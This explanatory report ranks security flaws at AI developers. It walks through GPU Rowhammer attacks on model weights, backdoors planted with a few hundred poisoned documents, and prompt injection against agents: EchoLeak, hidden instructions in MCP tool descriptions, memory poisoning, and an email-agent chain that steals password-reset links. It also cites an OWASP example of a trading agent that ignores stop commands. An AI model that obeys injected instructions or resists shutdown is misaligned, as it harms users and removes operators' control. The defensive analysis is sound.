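A developer can undo this by reloading the model, and detect it by comparing the weights in memory with a fingerprint of the original. That check misses attacks that leave the weights unchanged. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues also cut accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in the math library that runs the model. Tampering with the stored master copy could do more damage because every machine would load the altered version, so the developer should store the fingerprint separately.

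Nvidia's main recommendation against these attacks was to turn on error correction, which worked for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed how to access the rows next to the target more often than the decoy rows that divert the memory's built-in defense. On the same type of GPU, it produced 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer and 45 in GPUBreach.

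Error correction can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. The GPU stops work about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. The researchers showed that an ordinary program could gain full control of the system even with error correction on.

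This changes the repair for W, which was either to turn on error correction on every machine or to stop sharing GPUs. A developer that spent the spring of 2026 turning on error correction would have learned in August that it provided only part of the expected protection. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, warned its members that a driver update alone doesn't fully fix the problem either. It advised them to start with shared machines, GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and systems where users can run any program.

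Error correction is still worth having because it makes the attack easier to detect. On the tested GPU, hammering caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until a reset. A developer can set an alarm for repeated uncorrectable errors long before it finishes replacing hardware.

Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack partially effective and describes such attacks as complex and largely theoretical. That fairly describes the attack rate so far, but it is a weak reason to postpone a repair that takes months, because the attack is starting to require less skill. The exploit code was due to become public on November 15, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

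A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

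An attacker could try this with little money or skill by publishing web pages and hoping that the developer collects them. The gibberish backdoor is fairly harmless. The researchers also planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, but they did so during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. An attacker would have to gain access to the fine-tuning data, which the developer or its contractors prepare. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor. The study doesn't show whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in much larger models, or whether it would survive the rest of their training.

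The priority of a fix for poisoned data depends on when the next training run starts. A filter protects the new model if it is finished before the run begins, but otherwise it may protect nothing until the following run. A developer with a run planned for January could reasonably put data checks ahead of W in December and behind it in February.

Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that training data poses the greatest overall risk of any component they examined. Their catalog of 31 classes of flaw follows the structure of an AI system, from training data and the splitting of text into tokens, through the model's layers, to the interfaces people use. A developer can use it to look for kinds of flaw that nobody has reported yet. It is less useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, because the risk of a whole class doesn't show how hard one flaw is to exploit or how much one fix would help.

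They also recommend managing some flaws as structural risks, with safeguards and monitoring, rather than as bugs to patch. That makes sense for flaws that no patch can remove, but a finding labeled "structural" can drop out of the queue without anyone being responsible for it. A developer could avoid this by keeping the fixable part in the queue and assigning the rest to a named person with a review date.

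### RAND's attackers and security levels

The 2024 RAND report ranks attackers by what they can put into a single operation. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
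| 4 | Leading states, in standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues match each attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 can probably stop the first three kinds of attacker but not the last two. The scale is useful for ranking because an attack moves to a lower level when it takes less skill. If W needs a state's resources today, a developer at SL3 may have decided to accept the risk. Once a team of ten could carry it out in a few months, W leaves the developer less protected than it thought.

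Two later projects build on these levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into requirements for data centers. It has 43 controls and aims for protection at that level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with facilities, hardware and staffing because developers have to plan these years ahead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to research secrets, which are harder to guard than weights because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads.

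Developers reveal little about their own security level. The speaker in *Security* could offer only a personal estimate because no public figures exist. Anthropic gave some indication in May 2025, when it announced protections designed to stop most attackers, including organized criminals, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, although Anthropic doesn't use that scale and may have improved its security since.

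### If criminals gain the abilities of states

A company that reached SL3 in 2024 could stop criminals at that time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to give attackers with fewer resources more and more power. If so, the same defenses will stop fewer criminals each year unless the company keeps testing them against current AI tools.

Some abilities that once required a state's resources are already within a crime syndicate's budget. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, a tenth of the limit in the table's third row. The evidence from guarded networks is less clear. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that the model found flaws within hours during a test with US intelligence agencies. A senator had said that it "broke into" almost all of the classified systems, but the official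 told the Associated Press that finding the flaws within hours didn't mean the model could exploit them just as quickly.

States also rely on things that an AI model can't supply, such as recruited employees, tampered equipment and access to buildings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists physical, insider and supply-chain security as parts of SL5, alongside cybersecurity. A criminal group with a very capable model would therefore probably get through a developer's software defenses well before it could match a state in these other areas.

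A developer can check which of its defenses work only because attackers lack skill. A complicated internal network is one example, since an AI agent can map it patiently. A limit on how fast data can leave the building, by contrast, also works against skilled attackers. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is 10 megabytes a second, copying them out would take about 28 hours, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit fails only if the attacker can switch it off or find another way out, so flaws that would allow either deserve a high rank.

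Many criminals may not want the weights. Running a large stolen model takes expensive hardware, and selling it means finding a buyer, while ransomware brings in money directly. But a group could steal weights on behalf of a state or threaten to publish them unless the developer pays. Both would become more practical if attackers became more capable, so a low rate of attacks today doesn't justify assuming the rate will stay low for the life of the hardware.

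### Two incidents in autumn 2026

In October 2026 it emerged that Cathedral, a months-old security startup, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents entered through another company's business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort.

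Anthropic said the agents didn't reach any model weights or the code of its AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post and considered the problem serious. He said connected software from suppliers is a risk for every company, but Anthropic could have managed it better.

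The incident shows that agents can quickly find an ordinary weakness at a leading developer. It is weaker evidence that agents could steal model weights, because nobody has shown that Cathedral tried to reach them or how many barriers remained. But a real thief would have kept going, and internal messages can reveal who has access to what, so a developer should count a flaw in its sales software as a possible first step toward theft.

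An OpenAI engineer is suspected of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Staff found it plugged into the back of a television on about September 30, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the engineer, who is presumed innocent, installed it about two days earlier without authority to enter the room. Officials described this as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports.

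OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). That is reassuring about the employee's other activities, but a microphone couldn't have copied the weights. It could have captured research secrets, and RAND says a person can pass some of these on in a brief conversation. Neither incident required an attack as difficult as W, which supports closing the ordinary routes first.

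### Where W belongs in the queue

Work on W can start right away even if the ordinary routes take priority. In the earlier sudden-collapse example, the chance of at least one theft within a year is 25%. If a theft would do $500 million of harm, the expected loss is $125 million. A team that assumed today's rate of 0.02 attacks a year would put the chance at 2% and the expected loss at $10 million, and might leave W at the bottom of the list.

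Because W takes so long to repair, it also helps to split the repair in two. First, the developer can stop running other people's programs on the GPUs that hold its best model, which may only take a change to how it assigns work. That change can go near the top of the queue, just behind K. Second, the developer can move the model to hardware with stronger memory. This takes months, so the developer should start planning it now and do it alongside the weekly fixes. If the first change blocks most of the attacks that use W, the hardware move becomes less urgent, because it would prevent only the remaining ones.

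A need for physical access would lower W's rank. Suppose the attacker had to attach equipment to the memory chips inside the data center, and only a few dozen employees could get that close. Even if AI supplied all the skill, the attack rate might rise to only 0.1 a year, not the 2 a year in that example. The chance of a theft within a year would then be a little under 4%, and the expected loss about $18 million. W would still matter, but several cheaper fixes could reasonably go first.

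W as reported doesn't qualify for this reduction, because it requires running a program on the GPU, not physical access. For flaws that do need physical access, the developer should check who has it. If the machines are in another company's data center, that company's staff and contractors count too. Many people also handle the equipment before it arrives. The need for physical access is a much weaker barrier if one visit is enough, since someone can plant a device and leave, as prosecutors allege happened at OpenAI.

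## Ranking flaws in agent software

If a model already works as an agent inside the victim's accounts, an attacker doesn't need to steal it. Flaws in agent software are usually faster to fix than W, the flaw that exposes model weights, but they are harder to score because the damage depends on what each customer has connected to the agent.

### Where a scaffold can fail

Most attacks on agents start with outside text, such as an email, web page or shared document. The model receives this text in the same stream as its user's instructions and can't reliably tell the two apart, so a prompt injection can make it act for the attacker.

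Connectors to tools and data expose agents to more outside text. Many agents connect through MCP servers, programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each server sends the agent a description of its tools. OWASP warns that attackers can hide instructions in these descriptions, which the model reads but users don't see, or register a server that imitates a legitimate one. Researchers have also found many MCP servers that accept connections from anyone on the same local network.

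Memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker spends weeks adding harmless-looking preferences to a marketing agent's memory, until the agent publishes an article with malicious links. The damage any of these attacks can do depends mostly on the agent's tool permissions.

| Flaw | Minor if | Serious if |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys text in an email | It only writes summaries for one person | It can send mail or run commands |
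| The agent can delete any file | It works on a copy | It works on the only copy |
| An MCP server accepts anyone nearby | It serves public data on a home network | It serves customer records on an office network |
| The agent saves unchecked text to memory | Each session starts fresh | Many users share the memory for months |

A developer who sells an agent to many customers has to choose one value of *H*, the harm from a successful attack, for all of them. Suppose an attack would cost 95% of customers $1,000 each and the other 5% $1 million each. The average is about $51,000, nearly all of it from the 5%. A developer who scored the flaw for a typical customer would set *H* at $1,000 and probably not fix it. The cheapest response might be to protect the 5% first, for example by changing a default setting for anyone who connects a payment system.

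### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3.

The attack began with an email to an employee. The email contained instructions worded as if for a human reader, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions made Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image, using a link format that its filter didn't catch. Without the employee clicking anything, the browser then requested the image through a Microsoft service that the page trusted, and the service passed the data to the attacker.

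Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customers who had been attacked. It rated the attack's complexity Low, although it took specialists to work out the attack. That follows FIRST's rule that CVSS scores don't account for the expertise needed to develop an exploit.

EchoLeak combined several bypasses, and it scored 9.3 because one team found them all and reported them together. If different people had reported the missed link format and the trusted service months apart, each report might have looked like a minor bug.

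Coding agents have similar flaws, and they often hold keys to other systems. In January 2026, Anthropic disclosed CVE-2026-21852 in its coding agent, Claude Code. A settings file in a malicious code repository could redirect the agent's requests to an attacker's server. The agent sent those requests, which could include the user's access key, before asking whether the user trusted the repository. The flaw's published score was 5.3 ("Medium"). The theft of a key with a low spending limit might do little harm, but the theft of a key that a whole team shares could lead to a larger attack.

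### How three medium flaws can take over an account

Suppose an email agent has three open findings, each with a CVSS score of about 5:

- It obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail.
- It can read every message, including password resets.
- It can forward mail to any address without asking.

Anyone can ask a website to send the victim a password-reset link. An attacker could do that, then email the victim hidden instructions that tell their AI agent to forward the link, and take over the account. Scored as a single attack, this would get 9.1 under CVSS version 3.1, or 7.4 if the analyst rates the attack complexity High because the attack is unreliable. FIRST allows analysts to score a chain of flaws as a whole, but someone has to notice that the flaws can be combined.

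The success rate of a multi-step attack depends on whether its steps are independent. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each works 20% of the time when tested separately. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But all three steps depend on whether the model follows instructions in the attacker's text. If it follows them at the first step, it might have an 80% chance of following them at each later step. The whole attack would then work 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% of the time, 16 times as often.

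An AI agent that can search for chains would also increase the number of attempts. Suppose one skilled attacker a month finds and tries this chain, and automated search would raise that to 50 attempts a month.

| | Independent steps | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.8% | 12.8% |
| Successes a month from 1 attempt | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| Successes a month from 50 attempts | 0.4 | 6.4 |

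The figures correspond to a range from one stolen account in about ten years to more than six a month. If each takeover costs $50,000, the expected loss ranges from $400 to $320,000 a month, even though the flaws and their scores don't change.

If the attacker can retry a failed step without starting over, ten tries at each step raise the chance of completing even the independent chain from 0.8% to 71%. An agent would keep retrying across hundreds of targets, which few people would do.

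Defenders may find it hard to check every combination of findings by hand. Forty open findings can form 59,280 three-step sequences, which would take one person about 4,900 hours to check at five minutes each. An experienced tester would skip most of them as pointless. A team can rule out pointless sequences more systematically by writing down what each finding requires and what it gives the attacker. A chain is possible wherever one finding gives the attacker what another requires.

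Nagaraja and Bahsi draw attack chains as trees that show which steps are alternatives, which the attacker needs together, and which must happen in order. In their healthcare example, the attack routes often passed through the same few points, so one defense could block several routes.

Breaking any one link stops the attack chain. The developer should credit the chain's whole expected loss to the cheapest fix that reliably breaks it, then rescore the other findings as if the chain were gone. Counting the same $320,000 for all three fixes would overstate the value of the second and third. A fix that breaks several chains gets credit for each. In the email example, the best choice is probably to require approval before the agent forwards mail, because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

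### Has AI made chaining easy?

In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, an article on the website of the bug bounty company HackerOne, Stephens argues that chaining vulnerabilities "took skill and time, but now it doesn't" because AI can do it. Stephens, who runs a security consultancy, once combined three bugs in a company's web application that scanners had no way to connect. One let the application send requests to internal addresses, another revealed the names of internal machines, and the third was an overly broad cloud permission. The bugs were rated medium, low and informational, but together they gave access to the company's cloud credentials.

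The example shows that chains matter, but a person built that chain. Stephens also describes finding surprising chains with AI tools, and cites HackerOne's figures for 2025, when reports of prompt injection rose by 540%, reports of agents with excessive permissions by 233%, and reports of insecure plugins by 212%. The number of reports HackerOne received could have risen because companies deployed more agents or because more people looked for flaws, and the figures don't measure how many chains AI has built. HackerOne also sells the kind of triage that the article recommends.

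Independent tests support part of the claim. Mythos Preview could complete AISI's 32-step attack on an undefended network, but the ARTEMIS agent had trouble recognizing flaws. That is a serious weakness for chaining, because the flaws useful in a chain often look harmless. We can reasonably conclude that chaining has become much easier for attackers with good models and some skill. There is less evidence that it no longer takes skill, and we still don't know how often real attackers use AI this way.

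As part of the remedy, Stephens wants teams to test whether each finding is exploitable in their own systems and move it down the queue if it isn't. This saves work on flaws that will never matter. But when skill barriers are falling, a failed exploit attempt is good evidence for only a few months, because next year's agent might complete a chain like S that this year's can't.

### Grading the worst action

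Developers can also test an agent with known attacks and grade what it does. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) proposes a scale based on the worst action the agent takes.

| Level | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | A control blocks a harmful action |
| L2 | A reversible action that affects only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affects only the user |
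| L4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | New access or privileges for someone |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that get worse |

Owiredu-Ashley applied the scale to 410 test runs in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, calendars and files, where the agent comes across hidden instructions. Of the four models tested, only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, took any harmful actions, so the results are better evidence about the scale than about current agents.

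One defense removed dangerous tools from those available to GPT-4o mini and cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%. In one of the 55 runs, however, the agent invited the attacker's address to a calendar event instead of sending an email. AgentDojo checked only for the email, so it counted the attack as a failure. The attack rated L4 on the new scale, but a developer relying on the success rate would have closed the finding.

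Another defense, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognize it. It lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs that reached L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. These counts are too small to show that spotlighting makes attacks more severe, but they are a reason to look at the worst cases as well as the success rate.

Owiredu-Ashley graded the runs with a program and then had three AI models grade 188 of them. The models matched the program between 86% and 97% of the time, but rated the only three L6 chains as L4. The lower rating may be right. In these attacks the agent sends information out and then deletes something. The paper's list rates sending to an outside address L4 and deleting an email or file L3, so it isn't clear that the actions get worse.

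The grade does not depend on attacker skill, so the scale helps a developer estimate harm but not the attack rate. The tests all used a standard injection that anyone could copy, so they show what an attacker with little skill can do. A developer could rerun them with an AI agent writing the injections and see whether the results get worse with each new model.

The levels describe the kind of harm but not the amount. For example, an agent that destroys the only copy of a user's thesis reaches L3, while one that invites a stranger to lunch reaches L4. The AgentDojo version also gives all read-only tools L0, so it would probably miss an attack like EchoLeak, in which the data left through an image request and the agent never sent or changed anything.

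### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on March 19, 2026. Its formula is

AIVSS = [*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *E*] × *M*

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1:

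- acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- control by natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behavior
- decisions that are hard to trace
- memory across sessions
- changing identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

*E* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed description exists, and 0.5 if neither does. *M* is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

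In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers. The attack's CVSS score is only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5. With *E* at 0.97 and *M* at 1, the result is 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 7.1, which is rated "High".

None of the ten factors measures attacker skill. Difficulty counts only through the CVSS score, and in this example the formula reduces each point of CVSS difference to 0.37 points in the final score. OWASP rates the attack's complexity High because the attack takes "significant skill and trial-and-error". FIRST's rules exclude skill from that rating, although the need to get past safety filters might justify High by itself.

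The falling skill barrier affects *E* more. OWASP recommends a default of 0.97, reasoning that prompt injections are written in plain language and that AI agents can turn a description of a flaw into an exploit. An analyst who uses the default in effect assumes that the barrier has already fallen. With *E* at 0.5, the same flaw scores 4.7, or "Medium". A developer could score S with both values and use the difference to measure how much the score depends on nobody having published the attack.

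AIVSS is less useful for deciding what to fix first. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of them are rated "Critical". OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so a team with those ten findings would have seven tied for top priority.

When most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than patching the flaw. That is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch fully removes, but it would be wrong for K, the missing login check, because the patch ends the attack. The formula doesn't account for whether a patch would stop the attack. If a patch reduced the CVSS score in the goal-changing example to zero, the AIVSS score would still be 6.3.

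The safeguards term has a similar problem. Even the strongest safeguards can lower a score by only a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional. Under the ranking rule, though, a safeguard that stops 95% of attacks would lower the priority of the remaining work by 95%.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* identifies them as North Korean. The attack began in June, when malware infected a computer during the installation of an AI coding tool, according to the Korean news report *바이낸스 63억 달러 해킹, 시작은 AI 코딩 도구 설치…사내 AI 도구까지 악용당했다* (채, 2026).

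The attackers also set up a fake recruitment process, and an engineer downloaded its "technical test", which contained malware. From there they moved between developers' machines until they reached a service that approves wallet transactions. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance's internal AI tools helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported unauthorized withdrawal requests and no evidence of a key leak, so the attackers don't seem to have needed the wallets' secret keys.

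The Binance theft is weak evidence that AI reduces the skill an attack needs. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out that Binance's preliminary account doesn't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. Fake job interviews and tampered downloads also work without AI. These attackers already had expertise and time, and Binance's own tool extended their reach.

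A skill barrier offers little protection against such attackers. Before the theft, an internal AI tool with a path to wallet engineers' machines might have looked like S, with no known exploit and several difficult steps before any money moved. But even a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $6.3 billion is an expected loss of about $6.3 million a year. Restricting the AI tool might not have stopped the theft, since the attackers already controlled developers' computers, but it would have closed one route to the wallets.

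The attack was also hard to stop. 채 reports that money kept leaving after Binance suspended withdrawals, partly because of a feature that lets a cryptocurrency wallet delegate control to other code. By November 3, Binance said about $2.85 billion in assets had been frozen or intercepted, though not necessarily recovered. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company also rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials.

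### Fixes that work against any attacker

Some fixes limit what an agent can do after an attacker has taken control of it, so they work as well against a state as against a beginner. The simplest is to remove permissions. An email agent rarely needs to read password reset emails, so blocking its access to them would barely affect users. Removing its ability to send mail would prevent far more harm, but would also make the agent much less useful.

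A developer can often avoid a dangerous combination of abilities by dividing them between agents. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in outside text and send information out. EchoLeak needed all three. One agent could read web pages with no access to private files, while another handled the files without reading the web. Neither agent could then do a job that needs both the web and private files, such as comparing a confidential contract with a supplier's website.

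Where an agent needs all three abilities, it can ask for approval before risky actions. Approval should cover irreversible actions and anything that sends information to a new recipient, whichever tool the agent uses. Owiredu-Ashley's list classes a calendar invitation as reversible, so a rule covering only irreversible actions would miss the way data got out in the AgentDojo test. For the most consequential actions, such as moving money, a second person should approve on a separate device, because an attacker who controls an employee's laptop may be able to approve them there.

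Approvals take up users' time. Suppose 10,000 people each use an agent that takes 200 actions a day, and each approval takes ten seconds. Approving every action would take each person 33 minutes a day, and most would soon stop reading the requests. At $60 an hour, five approvals per person per day would cost about $180,000 a month in total. That is worth paying if the email chain would otherwise cost $320,000 a month, the highest estimate, but not if it would cost $400, the lowest. Requiring approval only when the agent emails someone the user has never written to might reduce this to one approval a day, which would cost about $37,000 a month.

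Shorter memory also helps. In OWASP's example of the assistant whose goal an attacker gradually changes, removing memory between sessions lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.3 ("Medium"), but users would have to repeat their preferences each session. A shutdown control outside the agent doesn't affect users until someone needs it. OWASP describes a trading agent that ignores software commands to stop, so staff have to disconnect it from the network by hand while it loses money.

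Fully fixing flaw S requires a redesign of memory and permissions that could take several development cycles. But the attack fails if the agent needs approval to send private files to a new address, and a developer may be able to add that check in a day. The check should be among the first fixes made, and the redesign can follow on a normal schedule.

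## Building the queue and deciding when to score again

Adding an approval check for S and fixing the next flaw that resembles K each take a day. A team with time for only one needs a way to choose, and security researchers disagree about what evidence to use. Some would fix whatever attackers are exploiting now. Others argue that evidence of attacks comes too late, and would spend more time defending against attacks that AI has only recently made possible.

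### The dispute over evidence

Prioritizing the flaws that attackers use saves a lot of work because they use so few. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) analyzed real attacks for Microsoft in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* and found that the attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of published flaws. They advise ranking flaws by how likely exploitation is, how exposed the affected system is and how far the damage could spread.

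*Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count by the small news site KBY Technologies, shows how much work this can save. Microsoft published 5,552 flaws of its own in the first eleven months of 2026, almost five times the 1,178 it published in the same months of 2025. The number of known attacks barely changed. Microsoft marked 21 of its flaws as exploited, compared with 23 the year before, and CISA added 41 Microsoft flaws to KEV in those months, up from 38.

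Severity scores wouldn't have picked out the right flaw to fix first. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) counts about 1,090 new Microsoft flaws that month, one of which attackers were already using. Childs puts that flaw at the top of the list for this reason, but its CVSS score was 6.5, so a team working down from the highest scores would probably have reached it late.

Many organizations haven't yet managed even this simple policy. The credit rating agency Moody's found that they take a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws and 107 days to patch the rest, according to Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Exploited flaws are therefore patched only 20 days sooner. The data are from February 2026, and Moody's warns that patching times may have changed since. The data also describe organizations installing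 other companies' patches, so they don't show how fast an AI developer can write a fix. But they suggest that half of a developer's customers might still be running flawed agent software three months after the fix comes out.

The case against relying on current attacks is that the records lag behind what attackers can do. runZero's *KEVology* explains that public exploit code isn't enough to get a flaw into KEV. A flaw with no simple remedy can also be left out. For that reason, CISA still hadn't listed the Windows flaw behind the BlackLotus malware when runZero wrote, although the National Security Agency had published a guide to reducing the risk. Many flaws in AI systems have only partial remedies, so similar gaps seem likely for them.

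Rapid7's *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) calls KEV "retrospective by design" and adds that EPSS learned from past attackers, who may not have had today's AI. The security company presented its paper at a White House consultation in June 2026. It proposes that:

- vulnerability standards give credit for an exploit that an AI system has demonstrated and someone has verified
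- vulnerability records include information about how a flaw combines with others
- anyone who reports a flaw found by AI also explains whether attackers can reach it in practice

Rapid7 has a commercial interest in these changes. It sells a ranking product that it says already weighs reachability, exploitability and what attackers are targeting (Rapid7, 2025), so standards that required this information would probably help its sales. But its criticism of KEV and EPSS matches how both systems work, and the missing information would be useful regardless of who sold it.

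If the scoring had counted demonstrated exploits, some flaws could have moved up a queue before anyone used them. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used an AI system to investigate the Linux kernel and submitted 59 bug reports. They demonstrated eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. A developer can run a similar test on S by letting an agent attempt all three steps against a copy of the product. If the agent succeeds, the developer can raise the estimate of *r* without waiting for a real attack.

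Credit for a demonstrated exploit will become less useful as AI improves, though. GPT-5.5 already triggered nearly all the published memory flaws in Heldt and colleagues' tests. If agents can soon write an exploit for nearly every published flaw, a demonstrated exploit won't help a team decide which flaws to fix first. It would be more useful to record which model succeeded, how much help it had and what the attempt cost.

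Some evidence suggests that difficulty already gives limited protection. Action1's *Patch Tuesday August 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in a Windows networking driver that attackers were using in August 2026, even though it was rated High complexity because the attacker has to win a race condition. CrowdStrike's *Exploited Zero-Day Vulnerability in Windows Ancillary Function Driver for WinSock* gives its CVSS score as 7.0. Childs says that contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own overcome race conditions "all the time". Those contestants are experts, and the Windows attackers may have been too, so this evidence doesn't show that the skill barrier has fallen.

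Current attacks are a better guide than forecasts for repairs that take days. A developer can fix K almost as soon as the first attack appears, so a forecast adds little. For a repair that takes six months, evidence from attacks comes about six months too late, so Rapid7's argument is much stronger. Microsoft's flat count of exploited flaws is weak evidence about W or J because it covers neither model weights nor jailbreaks. Even for ordinary software, Childs warns that a drop in attacks on unpatched flaws doesn't mean less exploitation, because AI is better at working backward from a patch than at finding flaws in closed-source programs.

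### The four findings ranked

Ranking findings J, W, S and K shows how much the choice of evidence affects a queue. All the inputs below are invented, and they describe the full repair for each finding.

| Finding and repair | Successful attacks a year now | Harm per attack | How the rate changes | Repair time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: add the login check | 12 | $50,000 | Stays the same | 1 day | $1,000 |
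| S: redesign memory and permissions | 0.05 | $5 million | Doubles every 6 months | 9 months | $700,000 |
| J: run a broad classifier | 0.1 | $10 million | Jumps to 2 if the prompt becomes public | 1 month | $3.7 million |
| W: move the model to stronger hardware | 0.02 | $500 million, once | Jumps to 2 if the skill barrier collapses | 6 months | $60 million |

The hazard of a jump is 0.5 a year for both J and W. Fixing J costs $100,000 to train the classifier, plus $300,000 a month in false alarms for a year. The classifier stops 80% of J's attacks, while the other repairs stop all of the attacks they target. J is also assumed to keep working on the developer's newer models, because otherwise it would matter less as other tools caught up.

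Each score is the loss that the developer avoids by starting the repair today instead of in a year, divided by the repair cost. The two plans differ only during the year after an immediate repair would take effect, which for S runs from month 9 to month 21. Over that year, the attack rate would rise from 2.8 to 11.3 times today's, so the developer can expect 0.31 attacks, compared with 0.05 at today's rate. At $5 million each, they would cost about $1.5 million. Dividing that by the $700,000 repair cost gives a score of 2.2.

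For W, the developer needs the probability that the first theft happens within the year. That probability is 2% if attacks continue at today's rate and 31% if the estimate allows for the barrier collapsing.

The pessimistic column doubles the hazard for J and W to 1 a year and shortens the doubling time for S to four months.

| Finding | Constant rate | Falling barrier | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
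| K | 600 (1st) | 600 (1st) | 600 (1st) |
| S | 0.36 (2nd) | 2.2 (3rd) | 5.7 (2nd) |
| J | 0.22 (3rd) | 1.2 (4th) | 1.9 (4th) |
| W | 0.16 (4th) | 2.6 (2nd) | 3.8 (3rd) |

K ranks first every time, so the team can fix it before settling any argument about AI. W moves the most, from last place to second. With a constant rate, S, J and W all score below 1, so the team would reject those repairs instead of only postponing them. All three are worth doing if the barrier falls.

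S overtakes W in the pessimistic case, even though W's harm is much greater, because the developer can lose the weights only once and W's expected loss therefore can't exceed $500 million. Attacks on S keep multiplying, and S takes longer to repair, so the comparison extends into the months when those attacks are most frequent.

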